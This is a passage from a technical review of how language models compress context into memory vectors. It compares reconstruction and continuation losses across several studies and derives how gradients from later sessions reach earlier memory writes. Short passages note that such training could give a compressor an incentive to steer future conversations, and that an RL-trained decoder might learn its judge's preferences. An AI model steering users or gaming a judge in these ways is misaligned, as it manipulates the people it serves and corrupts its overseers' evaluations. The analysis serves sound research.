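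The researchers saw a similar decline in question answering when the decoder restored the documents as text and a model then answered from that text. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several connected facts, the word-overlap score was 33.3 with the original documents and 9.1 with no documents. At a compression ratio of 4, the score was 24.1 for Qwen3 0.6B, 16.9 for 8B and 14.6 for 32B.

### What BLEU hides

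BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, so changing one word in a 250-word passage spoils one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four. This lowers BLEU from 1 to about 0.99, whether or not the change alters a fact. A BLEU of 0.97 therefore means roughly three isolated changes in such a passage, and a BLEU of 0.90 means about ten. LLaMA 90B could make fewer errors than LLaMA 3B overall but more errors that alter facts.

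The scores also come from different texts. BLEU was measured on ordinary web pages, where common knowledge is usually right. If a memory leaves out Einstein's birthplace, a decoder that guesses "Germany" restores most passages correctly and raises its BLEU score, but it gets a passage that says "France" wrong.

A reconstruction loss does penalize overwriting. If the decoder gives "France" a probability of 0.01, the loss for that word is 4.6, more than for almost any other word in the sentence. For that passage alone, the unusual birthplace would be one of the most valuable things to store. But a compressor is trained to minimize the average loss over all its training data. If one birthplace in a thousand contradicts what the models predict, treating all of them as ordinary adds less than 0.005 to the average loss per birthplace. Web text therefore provides little training in keeping facts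 that look wrong.

Some of the gap between BLEU and the question scores remains hard to explain. On web text at a ratio of 4, LLaMA 90B answered only 57% of questions about a passage's main topic, compared with 75% for LLaMA 3B, yet three changed words in 250 would rarely alter the main topic. The passages behind these questions may be much harder to restore than the average web page, or some of the errors may come from how the decoder answers the questions rather than from the restored text. A score for the uncompressed passages would help to tell these explanations apart, but the main results don't include one.

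Filtering out easy passages also exaggerates the differences between the compressors. The researchers discarded a passage if all five Qwen3 compressors scored above 0.8 on it at a ratio of 16. This kept every passage on which at least one of them did badly but reduced the total, so error rates rose for all the compressors and the gaps widened. The ranking of the Qwen3 models should be the same without the filter, but the percentages do not show how often a compressor would change a fact in ordinary use.

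### Testing the explanation

A mismatch between a very large compressor and a smaller decoder is unlikely to be the main cause, although the results of Lv and colleagues make it an obvious possibility. *When Less is More* tests this by pairing a Qwen3 32B compressor with a decoder of the same size and family. At a ratio of 16, this pair scored 0.63 and 0.74 on the two sets of unusual facts, while a 4B compressor with a 4B decoder scored 0.66 and 0.81. The large pair also did worse on both sets of wording questions, although its BLEU score was higher, at 0.86 against 0.79.

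The researchers propose instead that larger compressors spread their memories over more directions. They measure this spread by effective rank, which is close to 1 if the vectors lie along a single line and equals the number of dimensions if they spread evenly. They argue that a wider spread captures more general meaning and leaves common facts close enough to compete with the unusual fact in the source. Effective rank rises with size, but its increases match the errors poorly. From Qwen3 0.6B to 4B, it rises from 857 to 1,067 while the score on unusual facts stays about the same. From 8B to 32B, it rises only from 1,134 to 1,169, yet the score drops.

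They also changed the rank directly, which is better evidence than a correlation. They removed the weakest directions from the memories of the 8B compressor at a ratio of 16. A mild cut raised the score on one set of unusual facts from 0.893 to 0.910, which closed 36% of the gap to the 4B compressor. It closed 17% of the gap on wording questions. Stronger cuts made everything worse. So the spread of the memory may contribute to the problem, but most of the gap has another cause. The test did not include the 32B or 90B compressors, where the problem is largest.

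The evidence offered for semantic drift is the decoder's uncertainty about each next token under teacher forcing. It was higher with larger compressors than with medium-sized ones, so more than one continuation remained plausible. This is difficult to reconcile with the larger compressors' lower training losses, because a decoder's average uncertainty on a text equals its average loss if its probabilities are accurate. Both findings could be true if the training curves combine reconstruction with continuation, since a large compressor might improve mainly on continuation, or if the decoder is less certain than it should be.

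Two features of the set-up might also explain the drop. In the LLaMA family, it starts at the 11B model, and the 11B and 90B models are image-and-text models from which the researchers removed the image part. However, Qwen3 32B shows a similar drop without this complication. The researchers also trained all the compressors with the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. A rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one and damage some of what it had already learned. The low training losses make this less likely but don't rule it out.

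The balance between the two losses could also matter. The researchers varied it for the 0.6B and 4B compressors, and equal weights worked best or nearly best. With only a tenth of the weight on continuation, the 0.6B compressor's BLEU score fell from 0.95 to 0.90, so placing more weight on reconstruction made reconstruction worse. But neither of these models shows the problem, so the test is weak evidence on whether a different balance would help the large ones. In a second run, on scientific abstracts, the 8B compressor had slightly higher BLEU than the 4B one, 0.77 against 0.76, but lower scores on all four sets of questions. The pattern is therefore not limited to one collection of training text, although its cause is still unknown.

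### What each loss tends to keep and lose

The table combines these results with those on gist tokens and summary vectors. ICAE and the compressors in *When Less is More* were trained on reconstruction and continuation together, so the third and fourth rows describe the two objectives combined.

| Training signal | Tends to keep | Tends to lose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on activations | Features that vary a lot | Features that vary little, even if later tasks need them | The two-feature example |
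| Attention reconstruction | What the layer reads from old activations | What the layer no longer attends to | The definition of the loss |
| Text reconstruction with enough slots | Nearly all the wording of normal text | Some words with likely substitutes, and most of any text unlike the training data | Ge and colleagues |
| Text reconstruction with a very large compressor | Most of the wording | Facts that contradict common knowledge, and who did what to whom | *When Less is More* |
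| Continuation loss | The subject, and names likely to come up again | Surprising remarks, long exact strings, and context needed just after a segment boundary | Deng and colleagues |
| Task loss | What the training prompts ask for | Exact wording that few prompts require | Mu and colleagues |

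## Whether recoverable memory is usable memory

A memory is recoverable if a trained decoder can restore the context from it, and usable if a model that reads it can answer questions and continue the text about as well as it could from the context itself. Usable memory must keep much of the context recoverable, because a model cannot answer unforeseen questions from a memory that has lost most of the context. Recoverable memory is not necessarily usable, because a model may be able to recite a text from memory and still fail to answer a question about it.

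### What next-token training leaves in one vector

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, argues that next-token prediction does little to make a model store its input. Predicting a token usually requires only a few earlier tokens, which the model can attend to directly, so the loss can fall without any single vector storing the whole passage. This becomes a problem when a vector replaces the passage, because later predictions may depend on any part of it.

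Badger also makes the point mathematically, arguing that next-token prediction gives the same output for many different inputs, so the input can't be recovered from the output. This argument is less convincing because the hidden vectors can still differ for every input, and Badger accepts that they almost always do over any finite set of texts. The paper therefore uses a practical standard, under which a vector holds a text if a decoder can learn to restore it with about 24 hours of training on an H100 processor.

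To apply this standard, Badger trained small models on educational web text, froze them, and took the last layer's output at the final token of a 512-token passage. A new decoder then learned to restore all 512 tokens from that one vector. The two architectures were a transformer, with 512 numbers per vector, and a masked mixer, with 1,024. A masked mixer replaces attention with learned weights between positions, and these weights are the same for every text. The table gives the share of tokens restored correctly.

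| Training of the encoder | Masked mixer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Next-token prediction | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Reconstruction, then frozen and given a new decoder | 77.0% | 33.5% |
| Reconstruction, with the decoder it trained with | 91.8% | 43.3% |
| Reconstruction, then document retrieval | 5.5% | – |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, since in both a new decoder had to learn to read a frozen encoder. Next-token training barely improved on random parameters. After reconstruction training, the transformer did much worse than the mixer, but its vectors were half as wide, and it restored 95.4% of the tokens in 256-token passages. The last row shows that recoverability is fragile. When Badger further trained a reconstruction-trained encoder to match queries with documents, the encoder lost nearly everything it had learned to store.

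Larger models did no better. A decoder working from the final vector of a Llama model with about a billion parameters recovered 34.8% of tokens in 16-token passages but only 5.3% in 512-token passages.

These results don't mean that language models forget what they read, because an ordinary transformer keeps the keys and values of every token and doesn't need to pack a passage into its final vector. Next-token training can also preserve more of the text than these results suggest. Deng and colleagues' probe recovered most of the text from gist tokens that each stood for four tokens, while Badger's figures apply to the much harder case of hundreds of tokens in one ordinary vector.

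### Training the decoder to read what is there

Badger then built a memory model in which an encoder turns each 256-token chunk into one vector, and a decoder reads the vectors of earlier chunks along with the tokens of the current one. With a continuation loss alone, the vectors again held little of the text. The combined loss adds a second term of equal weight:

L′ = L(next token in ordinary text) + L(next token in copied text)

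For the second term, Badger repeats a 512-token passage and scores only the repetition. The decoder receives the original passage as memory vectors, along with the correct tokens of the repetition so far, as in teacher forcing. In a harder version called blank copy, the decoder must predict the repetition from the memory vectors alone. The table gives the share of tokens predicted correctly.

| Training loss | Ordinary text | Copied text |
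|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Combined, with ordinary copying | 42.1% | 86.1% |
| Combined, with blank copying | 41.5% | 50.6% (no preceding tokens) |

In the first row, the model predicts a passage it has already read barely better than a new one, so the memory vectors are almost useless. The combined loss doubles accuracy on copied text but lowers accuracy on ordinary text by about one percentage point.

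In one failed attempt, Badger trained a decoder to copy text using memory vectors from a frozen encoder that had already learned reconstruction. The vectors contained nearly the whole text, but the decoder gained nothing from them. Badger's explanation is that a decoder can reduce its loss more easily by guessing from the tokens it sees, so it learns to do that and ignore the memory. Training worked when Badger started with blank copying, where memory was the decoder's only source, and restored the visible tokens afterwards. With the combined loss, this version copied 82.7% of tokens correctly.

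It is less clear whether such a model is better at real tasks. On LongBench, the combined loss raised the code completion score from 13.2 to 16.5, but every other score was below 4 out of 100 with either loss. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short text, both versions scored about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. These models were too weak to provide much evidence about question answering.

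### Perfect recovery under teacher forcing

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, tested usability in much stronger models. They started from Kuratov and colleagues' method of tuning one input vector for each text, and found that a vector can meet its standard of 99% accuracy under teacher forcing yet fail almost completely in free decoding. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for 1,568-token passages reached 99.1% accuracy under teacher forcing, but only 0.4% of the tokens matched in free decoding.

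The difference arises because the first two tokens were wrong in every passage, so free decoding diverged from the correct text immediately. This is probably because the decoder has to produce the opening from the vector alone, whereas for later tokens it is also given the correct preceding words. Tripling the weight of the first two tokens in the loss reduced errors on the first token from 100% of passages to 28%, but the second was still wrong in 96%.

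The result varies considerably between runs. Another set of vectors reached 99.96% under teacher forcing and 40% in free decoding, with a standard deviation of 49 points. A spread that wide suggests that the model reproduced some passages almost completely and failed near the start of most of the others.

Progressive cramming avoids the 99% threshold. It tunes the vector until the model predicts the first token correctly, then the first two, and so on, starting each time from the previous solution. It stops when it can't reach perfect accuracy within a fixed number of steps. A single vector for Llama-3.1-8B held 1,438 tokens on average.

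In practice, 100% accuracy under teacher forcing does not guarantee perfect free decoding, though it would in exact arithmetic. Tarasov and colleagues equate the two in their main results but correct this in an appendix, where they report that free decoding restored only about 68% to 70% of the text for Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Pythia-1.4B. Tuning stops as soon as the correct token is barely ahead of the runner-up. The software adds up attention in a different order for texts of different lengths, and the resulting rounding differences can reverse this narrow lead. Free decoding reached 100% for Llama when tuning required a clear lead for every token and gave extra weight to tokens that lacked one, but the vector then held only 700 tokens.

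### What the same vectors do to answers

To test usability, Tarasov and colleagues tuned a separate vector for each benchmark question until it reproduced the question's text. They then placed the vector before that text and had the model choose among four answers. The model still had the full text, so it could have ignored the vector. The table shows accuracy without and with the vector, and the with-vector figure covers only cases in which the vector restored the text perfectly under teacher forcing. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

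| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, a vector that encodes the text perfectly lowers the HellaSwag score by 21 points. The table excludes cases of imperfect recovery, which made up under 3% of the total for this model, so they cannot be the cause of the drop.

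The paper also tests SmolLM2-1.7B with the compressed vector replacing the text, as a compressed memory normally would. When the researchers scored only the tokens of each answer, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 53.9% with the text to 30.9% with the vector alone. On the harder ARC-Challenge, it fell from 40.3% to 22.9%, slightly below chance.

The last test used MMLU, a set of exam questions, and required the model to write its answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.2% normally. It scored 48.1% with a vector that encoded only the five worked examples in the prompt, and 0% with a vector that encoded both the examples and the question. In the latter case, none of its outputs contained a readable answer.

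As a control, the researchers put a random vector in the same place. Accuracy was 62.7%, so adding an unfamiliar vector does little harm by itself. The harm from the tuned vector must therefore come from what tuning put into it. A second control, using a vector tuned on unrelated text, would show whether the harm depends on the content or on tuning itself.

The zero could have occurred even if the model's understanding was intact. Tuning made the prompt's own words the most likely output after the vector. If the model had to answer straight after the vector, it would probably recite the prompt and produce no readable answers. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of damage, because there the model only had to rate answers that the researchers supplied.

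### Where in the model the damage occurs

In some layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a large share of attention went to the tuned vector, so the vector seemed to draw attention away from the text. Tarasov and colleagues tested this with attention knockout, which stops all other positions from attending to the vector in chosen layers and leaves the rest of the computation alone.

They first blocked one layer at a time. Blocking an early layer sharply reduced recovery of the text but did not lower HellaSwag accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Blocking the late layers that attended most to the vector changed almost nothing.

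Then they blocked layers cumulatively. When they started from the first layer and moved up, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal after they had blocked only the first several layers, while recovery of the text collapsed. When they started from the last layer and moved down, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers. Both Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B showed this pattern.

The early layers therefore cause the harm, and the heavy attention in later layers is a side effect. The model also takes in the information it needs to restore the text in those early layers. The experiment found no set of layers that could be blocked to remove the harm while keeping the memory, since accuracy recovered only when the model was largely cut off from the vector.

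### How far tuned vectors resemble trained memory

These experiments show that a memory can be perfectly recoverable, at least under teacher forcing, without being usable. They are weaker evidence of how often a trained compressor has this problem, because tuning a vector for one text differs from training a network that must handle any text.

Many different vectors restore the same text. Tarasov and colleagues ran the tuning several times from one starting point with different step sizes, and the solutions ended up about one and a half times as far from each other as from the start. The reconstruction loss has no term that favours more usable solutions. In a test on 16 passages, a second loss pulled the model's activations towards those it has when reading the real text. Recovery stayed the same, and the number of coherent continuations rose from 8 to 10. The sample is too small for a firm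 conclusion, but the increase is what one would expect if usable solutions exist and the reconstruction loss alone doesn't favour them.

A compressor also needs one method that works for every text, which excludes most of these solutions. When the researchers restricted the vectors for 50 texts to a shared set of 256 directions, learned together with the vectors, each vector still held 742 tokens. When they used the same directions for 50 new texts, capacity dropped to about 9 tokens per vector. The solutions that store one text well are specific to that text, and a network that has to generalize probably learns a more regular one.

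Trained compressors also get training that the tuned vectors did not. ICAE learns from continuations and instructions as well as reconstruction, and some systems train the decoder to read the memory slots. The damage in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore a warning about the reconstruction loss, but measuring the damage in trained compressors requires experiments on them.

### Recitation and its remedy

Some of that evidence supports pretraining. Ge and colleagues found that an ICAE with 64 memory slots and a pretraining stage performed about as well as one with 128 slots and no pretraining. But their pretraining combined reconstruction with continuation, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

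*ARC-Encoder* (Pilchen, Grave and Perez, 2025) varied the two separately. Its compressor is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that averages groups of neighbouring positions in its last attention layer. A small network converts the results into vectors that a frozen decoder reads in place of words. Trained only on reconstruction, the system restored passages of up to about 128 tokens almost perfectly at a compression ratio of 16. On downstream tasks, however, the decoder tended to repeat the whole context instead of picking out the relevant part.

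This is a plausible result of the training. The frozen decoder is given the memory only as a cue to reproduce the original text, so the compressor learns to write vectors that trigger recitation. To address this, Pilchen and colleagues alternated between batches of reconstruction and batches of continuation. After each compressed passage, they placed one of two learned marker tokens to indicate whether the original text or its continuation should follow. At inference, they use only the continuation marker.

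They then varied the share of reconstruction batches and fine-tuned every version on the same tasks. The scores are averages over question answering, translation and summarization, with Mistral 7B as the decoder and a compression ratio of 8.

| Share of reconstruction batches | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39.8 |
| 20% | 41.6 |
| 50% | 41.5 |
| 100% | 37.5 |

Repeated fine-tuning of the standard version gave a standard deviation of 0.4, so the two mixtures are equally good and the two pure versions are worse. Continuation alone is the better of the pure versions. Pilchen and colleagues observed that the reconstruction loss falls first. They think reconstruction puts the compressor's output into a form the decoder can read, and training on continuation then gets the model to use the content. If so, a modest amount of reconstruction should be enough, which fits the result at 20%. The differences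 between pretraining losses persisted after fine-tuning on the task.

### A compressor that does better without reconstruction

Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion with Semantic-Anchor Compression (SAC). Instead of adding blank memory tokens, SAC divides the context into equal pieces, takes the middle token of each as a slot, and marks it with a learned vector. The compressor lets all tokens attend in both directions, and the keys and values of the marked tokens become the memory.

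SAC and 500xCompressor were trained on Llama-3.2-1B with different pretraining losses, then fine-tuned in the same way on questions. The table gives the average word-overlap score on six question-answering datasets of the kind used in fine-tuning.

| System and pretraining loss | Ratio 5 | Ratio 15 | Ratio 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, continuation | 63.6 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| SAC, both | 62.0 | 51.7 | 44.7 |
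| SAC, reconstruction | 56.6 | 49.9 | 44.0 |
| 500xCompressor, continuation | 53.2 | 49.8 | 44.5 |
| 500xCompressor, both | 55.3 | 49.4 | 43.2 |

Adding reconstruction lowered SAC's score at every ratio. For 500xCompressor, it helped at a ratio of 5, hurt at the higher ratios, and made almost no difference on datasets unlike the training data. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

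The version of SAC trained only on reconstruction restored text with a BLEU score of 99.9, against 98.2 for the version trained on both losses, yet it answered questions worse at every ratio. Across different systems, however, better recovery went with better answers. ICAE, 500xCompressor and EPL, which spreads its slots' position numbers over the whole context, scored 12, 87 and 97.5 for recovery in the same paper, and their question-answering scores rose in the same order. A better design seems to improve both recovery and answers, while improving recovery further within one design can make answers worse. This helps explain why supporters and critics of reconstruction can both cite real results.

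The small training budget may also help explain ICAE's score of 12. Liu and colleagues pretrained each system on 320,000 examples, less than 1% of the number Ge and colleagues used. The table shows what works with a small model and a short training run.

### Why orthogonal gradients do not prove harm

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. First, a memory that has to restore every token uses space on tokens no question will need. Second, they conclude that reconstruction interferes with continuation, because the cosine between the gradients of the two losses started high in training and soon fell to nearly zero. A cosine of 1 means that both losses push the parameters in the same direction, 0 means the directions are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

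If training takes a small step of size η against the reconstruction gradient g_R, the continuation loss changes by approximately −η(g_C · g_R), where g_C is the continuation gradient. When the two gradients are orthogonal, the product is zero, so to first order the step neither helps nor harms continuation. Direct conflict would give a negative cosine, so a zero cosine does not show on its own that the losses conflict. For example, the losses x² and y² always have orthogonal gradients, and training can bring both to zero.

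Near-zero cosines are also common. Two random directions in a space of a million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.001. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so even gradients of the same loss on two different batches can have a low cosine. Measuring that same-loss cosine would show how much of the drop is specific to the two objectives.

Losses with orthogonal gradients can still interfere with each other indirectly. The formula leaves out curvature, which matters when steps are large. The optimizer could also contribute, since AdamW, which Liu and colleagues used, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If the two losses contribute unrelated gradients of equal size, that typical size grows by a factor of √2, and the part of the step that comes from the continuation loss shrinks by about 29%. With a fixed number of steps, the model would learn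 continuation more slowly.

SAC's results are better evidence of harm than the gradient cosine. Adding a reconstruction loss raised its perplexity on continuations from 10.79 to 11.01 and lowered its question-answering scores. The cause could be limited space in the memory, slower learning, or both, and the gradient cosine doesn't distinguish between them.

### Reading a memory by writing part of it out

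Other work improves usability by changing the decoder but not the memory. In *Bridging the Memorization-Utilization Gap*, Ting, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that compressors now restore text almost perfectly but still lag behind full-context models on tasks. They list DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses text by encoding an image of it, among the recent methods that have improved recovery.

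The paper's own compressor averages the last layer's outputs over 16 tokens and converts the average into one slot. Two boundary tokens surround each slot, so the decoder's input shrinks by a factor of 5.3, although the paper reports a compression ratio of 16. Pretraining begins with equal amounts of reconstruction and continuation. The reconstruction loss soon falls below 0.1, while the continuation loss barely changes. The second phase therefore reduces reconstruction to 15% of the compression tasks. Continuation makes up 40%, and questions and summaries make up the rest.

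After fine-tuning on questions, Ting and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training favours those that earn a reward. The reward was 1 if another language model judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. They computed all the compressed memories before this stage and changed only the decoder, so any improvement from this stage must have come from the decoder making better use of the memories.

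The decoder learned to write out the passages it needed before answering. One question asks where the city ruled by the father of the mythological figure Ocnus lay in relation to Rome. Two models worked from compressed versions of the same context. The model without reinforcement learning invented a king called "Biberon" and a city called "Tiber". The model with reinforcement learning first restored the sentence that names Ocnus's father as king of Alba Longa, then the one that places Alba Longa 12 miles southeast of Rome, and answered correctly.

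Ting and colleagues explain this in terms of computation. To answer directly, the model must find a fact in a dense vector and reason about it at the same time. If it writes the passage out first, it spreads the work over many tokens and turns the relevant part of the memory back into ordinary text. Recitation was a fault in the ARC-Encoder experiments, but it becomes useful when the decoder restores only what the question requires.

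The paper reports that models with 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered over 98% of full-context performance on question answering and beat earlier compressors by more than 11 points. That margin is between whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the judge that supplied the rewards also scored the tests, so the model could have learned that judge's preferences. To guard against this, the researchers checked the main benchmarks with GPT-4o as a second judge.

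### When reconstruction helps

Reconstruction seems most useful when the decoder cannot yet use what the compressor produces. ARC-Encoder's compressor and decoder are different models, and mixing in some reconstruction raised its score by almost two points. SAC uses the same language model for both and takes its slots from the context's own tokens, so their keys and values are close to what the decoder already handles. It had little to gain from reconstruction, and adding it made the results worse. This explanation rests on a comparison of two studies that differ in many other ways. Nobody has tested it by adding reconstruction to one system and varying only how much its slots differ from what the decoder already handles.

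The effect of a reconstruction loss also depends on the compression ratio. In 500xCompressor, reconstruction raised scores by 2.0 points at a ratio of 5 and lowered them by 1.3 at a ratio of 51. Deng and colleagues' reconstruction loss for gist tokens helped recall only at low ratios. A loss that weighs every token is a reasonable way to prepare for unknown questions when the memory has room for most of the text, but with less room, it matters more that the loss does not account for how the text will be used.

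The kind of request also matters. Badger's results on copying and code completion suggest that reconstruction helps most with exact details, which continuation losses preserve poorly. For questions about the main subject of a passage, continuation training may be enough.

Storing recoverable information in memory does not help if the decoder ignores the memory or can only recite it. Badger had to hide the visible tokens before the decoder learned to read an almost complete memory, and Ting and colleagues needed a further training stage to get reliable answers from existing memories. For a compressor with enough slots, the evidence favours using reconstruction early and in moderation alongside continuation, then training the decoder on the tasks it will be used for. Recovery is still worth measuring afterwards, because a later training stage that updates the compressor can erase what it learned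 to store through reconstruction, as retrieval training did in Badger's experiment.

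## Which gradients reach a memory write from later sessions

The reconstruction loss for a single memory write contains nothing from later sessions. But training usually adds up losses over a sequence of sessions, and the memory from one session is an input to the next. Unless stop-gradients block it, a later loss can then change how the compressor learns to write earlier memories, even if every loss is a reconstruction loss.

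### The gradient for a single write

Let x_i be the context of session i and m_i the compressed memory at its end. A compressor f with parameters w computes m_i = f(x_i, m_(i−1)), and the reconstruction loss is R_i = −log P(x_i | m_i). The result below follows from applying the chain rule to this set-up and is not a finding from the papers on compression.

Suppose x_i is fixed data and m_(i−1) is behind a stop-gradient. The gradient of the loss is then

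dR_i/dw = (∂R_i/∂m_i) · (∂f(x_i, m_(i−1))/∂w)

Both factors depend only on the current context, the previous memory, and the current weights of the compressor and decoder, so changing the contexts or losses of session i+1 or later would not affect this gradient.

R_i has this property even without the stop-gradient, because m_(i−1) also comes from the past. The stop-gradient matters when training minimizes the sum R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n. Without it, the part of the total gradient that passes through write i is

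[∂R_i/∂m_i + (∂R_(i+1)/∂m_(i+1)) · (∂m_(i+1)/∂m_i) + …] · ∂f(x_i, m_(i−1))/∂w

The second term in the brackets measures how the next session's loss would change if the compressor had written m_i slightly differently. The later terms do the same for later sessions. A stop-gradient on m_i where session i+1 reads it removes every term except the first.

### The same calculation in numbers

In a simple example, a compressor multiplies its context x₁ = 2 by w = 0.5, giving the memory m₁ = 1. The decoder returns the memory unchanged, and a squared error replaces the log-probability. The reconstruction loss is R₁ = (2 − 1)² = 1, and its gradient with respect to w is 2(m₁ − x₁) · x₁ = −4. The gradient is negative, so training would raise w until it reached 1, where the memory equals the context.

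A later session adds a loss of (y − m₁)², where y is the value it needs from the memory. The gradient of this loss is 2(m₁ − y) · x₁, which is −8 if y = 3 and +4 if y = 0. The reconstruction gradient is −4 in both cases, so the total is −12 if y = 3 and 0 if y = 0. With y = 0, training leaves w at 0.5 and the memory at 1, halfway between the true context and y. With y = 3, the memory would settle at 2.5. In both cases, the later loss makes the memory a less accurate record of the first session.

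A second reconstruction loss can have a similar effect. Let the next memory be m₂ = 0.5 · m₁ + w · x₂, with x₂ = 4, so m₂ = 2.5. The loss is R₂ = (4 − 2.5)² = 2.25, and its derivative with respect to m₂ is −3. This gradient reaches w by two routes:

- Through the second write, it is −3 × 4 = −12.
- Through m₁ and the first write, it is −3 × 0.5 × 2 = −3.

A stop-gradient on m₁ reduces the second figure to 0 and leaves the first unchanged. Without it, the second session trains the first write to produce a larger m₁, which would have brought m₂ closer to 4. If x₂ had been 0, m₂ would have been 0.5, and the gradient of R₂ through the first write would have been +1. The later context therefore changes both the size and the sign of the gradient that reaches the first write, although R₂ measures only how well the second memory restores the second context.

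### Contexts that depend on earlier memory

The derivation assumes that x_i is fixed, which is not always true. An assistant that reads m₁ may help produce the second context, for example by writing half of the next conversation. Suppose x₂ = 4 · m₁ in the example. Then x₂ is still 4, but it now depends on the first write.

If gradients can pass through x₂ as well as through the memory, R₂ becomes (4m₁ − 2.5m₁)² = 2.25 · m₁². The gradient through the first write is then +9 instead of −3, so minimising the second session's loss pushes m₁ towards a smaller value. This happens because a memory of 0 would make the next context 0 too, which is trivial to restore. A stop-gradient on the memory alone makes this worse, because it removes the −3 but leaves the +12 that arrives through the context.

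If gradients from a later session's reconstruction loss reach an earlier memory write through the content being reconstructed, they give the compressor an incentive to make future contexts simpler, which is a form of steering. Gradients normally cannot pass through text, because choosing a token is not differentiable. They can pass through hidden activations, so a compressor trained to reconstruct activations needs a stop-gradient on its targets, as in the Compressive Transformer. Even with text, rewards could create the same incentive without any gradient path.

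### How far recurrent memory carries a gradient

The gradient along an open path may be very small. In the example, the second write keeps half of m₁, so each further session halves the gradient that returns to the first write. Ten sessions later, the gradient has been multiplied by 0.5¹⁰, or about one thousandth.

Experiments by Chevalier and colleagues suggest that a long gradient path is neither sufficient nor necessary for using old memory. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 30,720 tokens, in 20 compression steps. They did not cut the gradients in the Recurrent Memory Transformer, which rewrites its memory at each step. Its predictions for the last segment did not improve when the preceding text grew from 14,336 to 28,672 tokens. The AutoCompressor's predictions did improve, although its gradients stopped after two compression steps, probably mainly because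 it keeps the summary vectors of every segment.

Long gradient paths also use a lot of GPU memory. With 2.7 billion parameters, the Recurrent Memory Transformer ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU, while the AutoCompressor fit in 75 gigabytes.

In ordinary use, gradients usually can't flow back past the start of a session anyway. Chevalier and colleagues also compressed collections of 10 billion tokens in advance and stored the summary vectors on disk, at about 5 terabytes per collection. An AutoCompressor later retrieved vectors for up to ten passages to help predict new text. Vectors loaded from disk lack the record of computation that backpropagation needs. The vectors still lowered perplexity by 3.7% when the model used ten passages, without further training for this use, so a memory can help a session that had no part in training it.

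### Losses on later text

Continuation and task losses send gradients from later tokens through the decoder to the memory slots, without any recurrence. Liu and colleagues describe the continuation loss as a way to make the compressor plan for future context. In the numerical example, the later text supplies y.

These losses send gradients from a later session to an earlier memory write only if a single training example includes both sessions. Ge and colleagues took each passage and its continuation from the same text, so their compressor learned what helps within one document. A developer could instead join Monday's conversation to Tuesday's, compress the first and compute the loss on the second. The loss formula would be the same, but gradients from Tuesday's tokens would reach Monday's memory write.

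With a fixed transcript, this training still gives the compressor no direct credit for changing what happens on Tuesday. The words are already in the data, so the compressor can lower the loss only by storing information that makes them easier to predict. It has an incentive to steer the later session when that session's outcome depends on the memory and training rewards some outcomes over others.

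### MERLIN and the prediction of later rewards

A loss can also use later events as its target. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung et al., 2018) describes MERLIN, a DeepMind agent that explores simulated 3D environments. At each step t, a predictor network compresses the agent's observations into a vector z_t of roughly a hundred numbers and writes it to a row of an external memory. A separate policy network reads the memory and chooses the agent's actions. A stop-gradient between the two networks prevents the policy's loss from changing what the predictor writes.

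This does not isolate the memory from later rewards, because the predictor's own loss includes them. One part of the loss is reconstruction. From z_t, small decoders restore the current image, the agent's velocity, any text instruction, and the previous action and reward. Another part is the squared error in predicting the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted. Apart from the exact discount on the last term, the target is

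return at t = r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + … + a discounted estimate of everything after the window

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor below 1. The window is the series of steps over which training computes gradients. In the 3D tasks it lasted 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, while the longest task took six minutes. The target therefore contains actual rewards from at most 1.3 seconds ahead. For later rewards, it uses the network's own estimate, learned from other experience. A reward that typically arrives a minute later can influence the target through this estimate without a gradient travelling back over that minute.

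Wayne and colleagues tested whether return prediction changed what MERLIN encoded. In the standard agent, the predicted return was most sensitive to the image pixels that showed the goal object. This pattern did not develop in an agent trained with the return-prediction gradient blocked before it reached z_t. They also varied the weight of the return prediction in the loss. A higher weight made z_t vary more with the expected reward, a lower weight left more visual detail in it, and performance dropped at both extremes. Later rewards therefore shaped the memory, even though the policy's gradients never reached it.

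The return-prediction loss trains MERLIN to store information that is relevant to reward, but it does not directly credit a write for leading to more reward. A correct prediction has the same squared error whether the return is 0 or 10.

A comparison agent in the same paper, RL-MEM, did receive that credit because its policy loss also trained its memory writes. If actions based on a stored vector earned more than expected, training strengthened the computation that wrote the vector. This is a small-scale example of scoring memory by later outcomes, and it worked poorly over long delays. On a few tasks, a window ten times as long improved RL-MEM, but MERLIN still did better and needed much less training. Wayne and colleagues argue that the problem will grow for long-lived agents, because sending a gradient back over 24 hours requires a record of all the network's states from that day. At MERLIN's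 15 steps per second, that is about 1.3 million steps.

The compute required is only a practical obstacle. MERLIN has a stop-gradient between the policy and the memory, but Wayne and colleagues report that it is not necessary and that they included it to show that the two parts are independent. Removing it would let the policy's loss train the writes directly.

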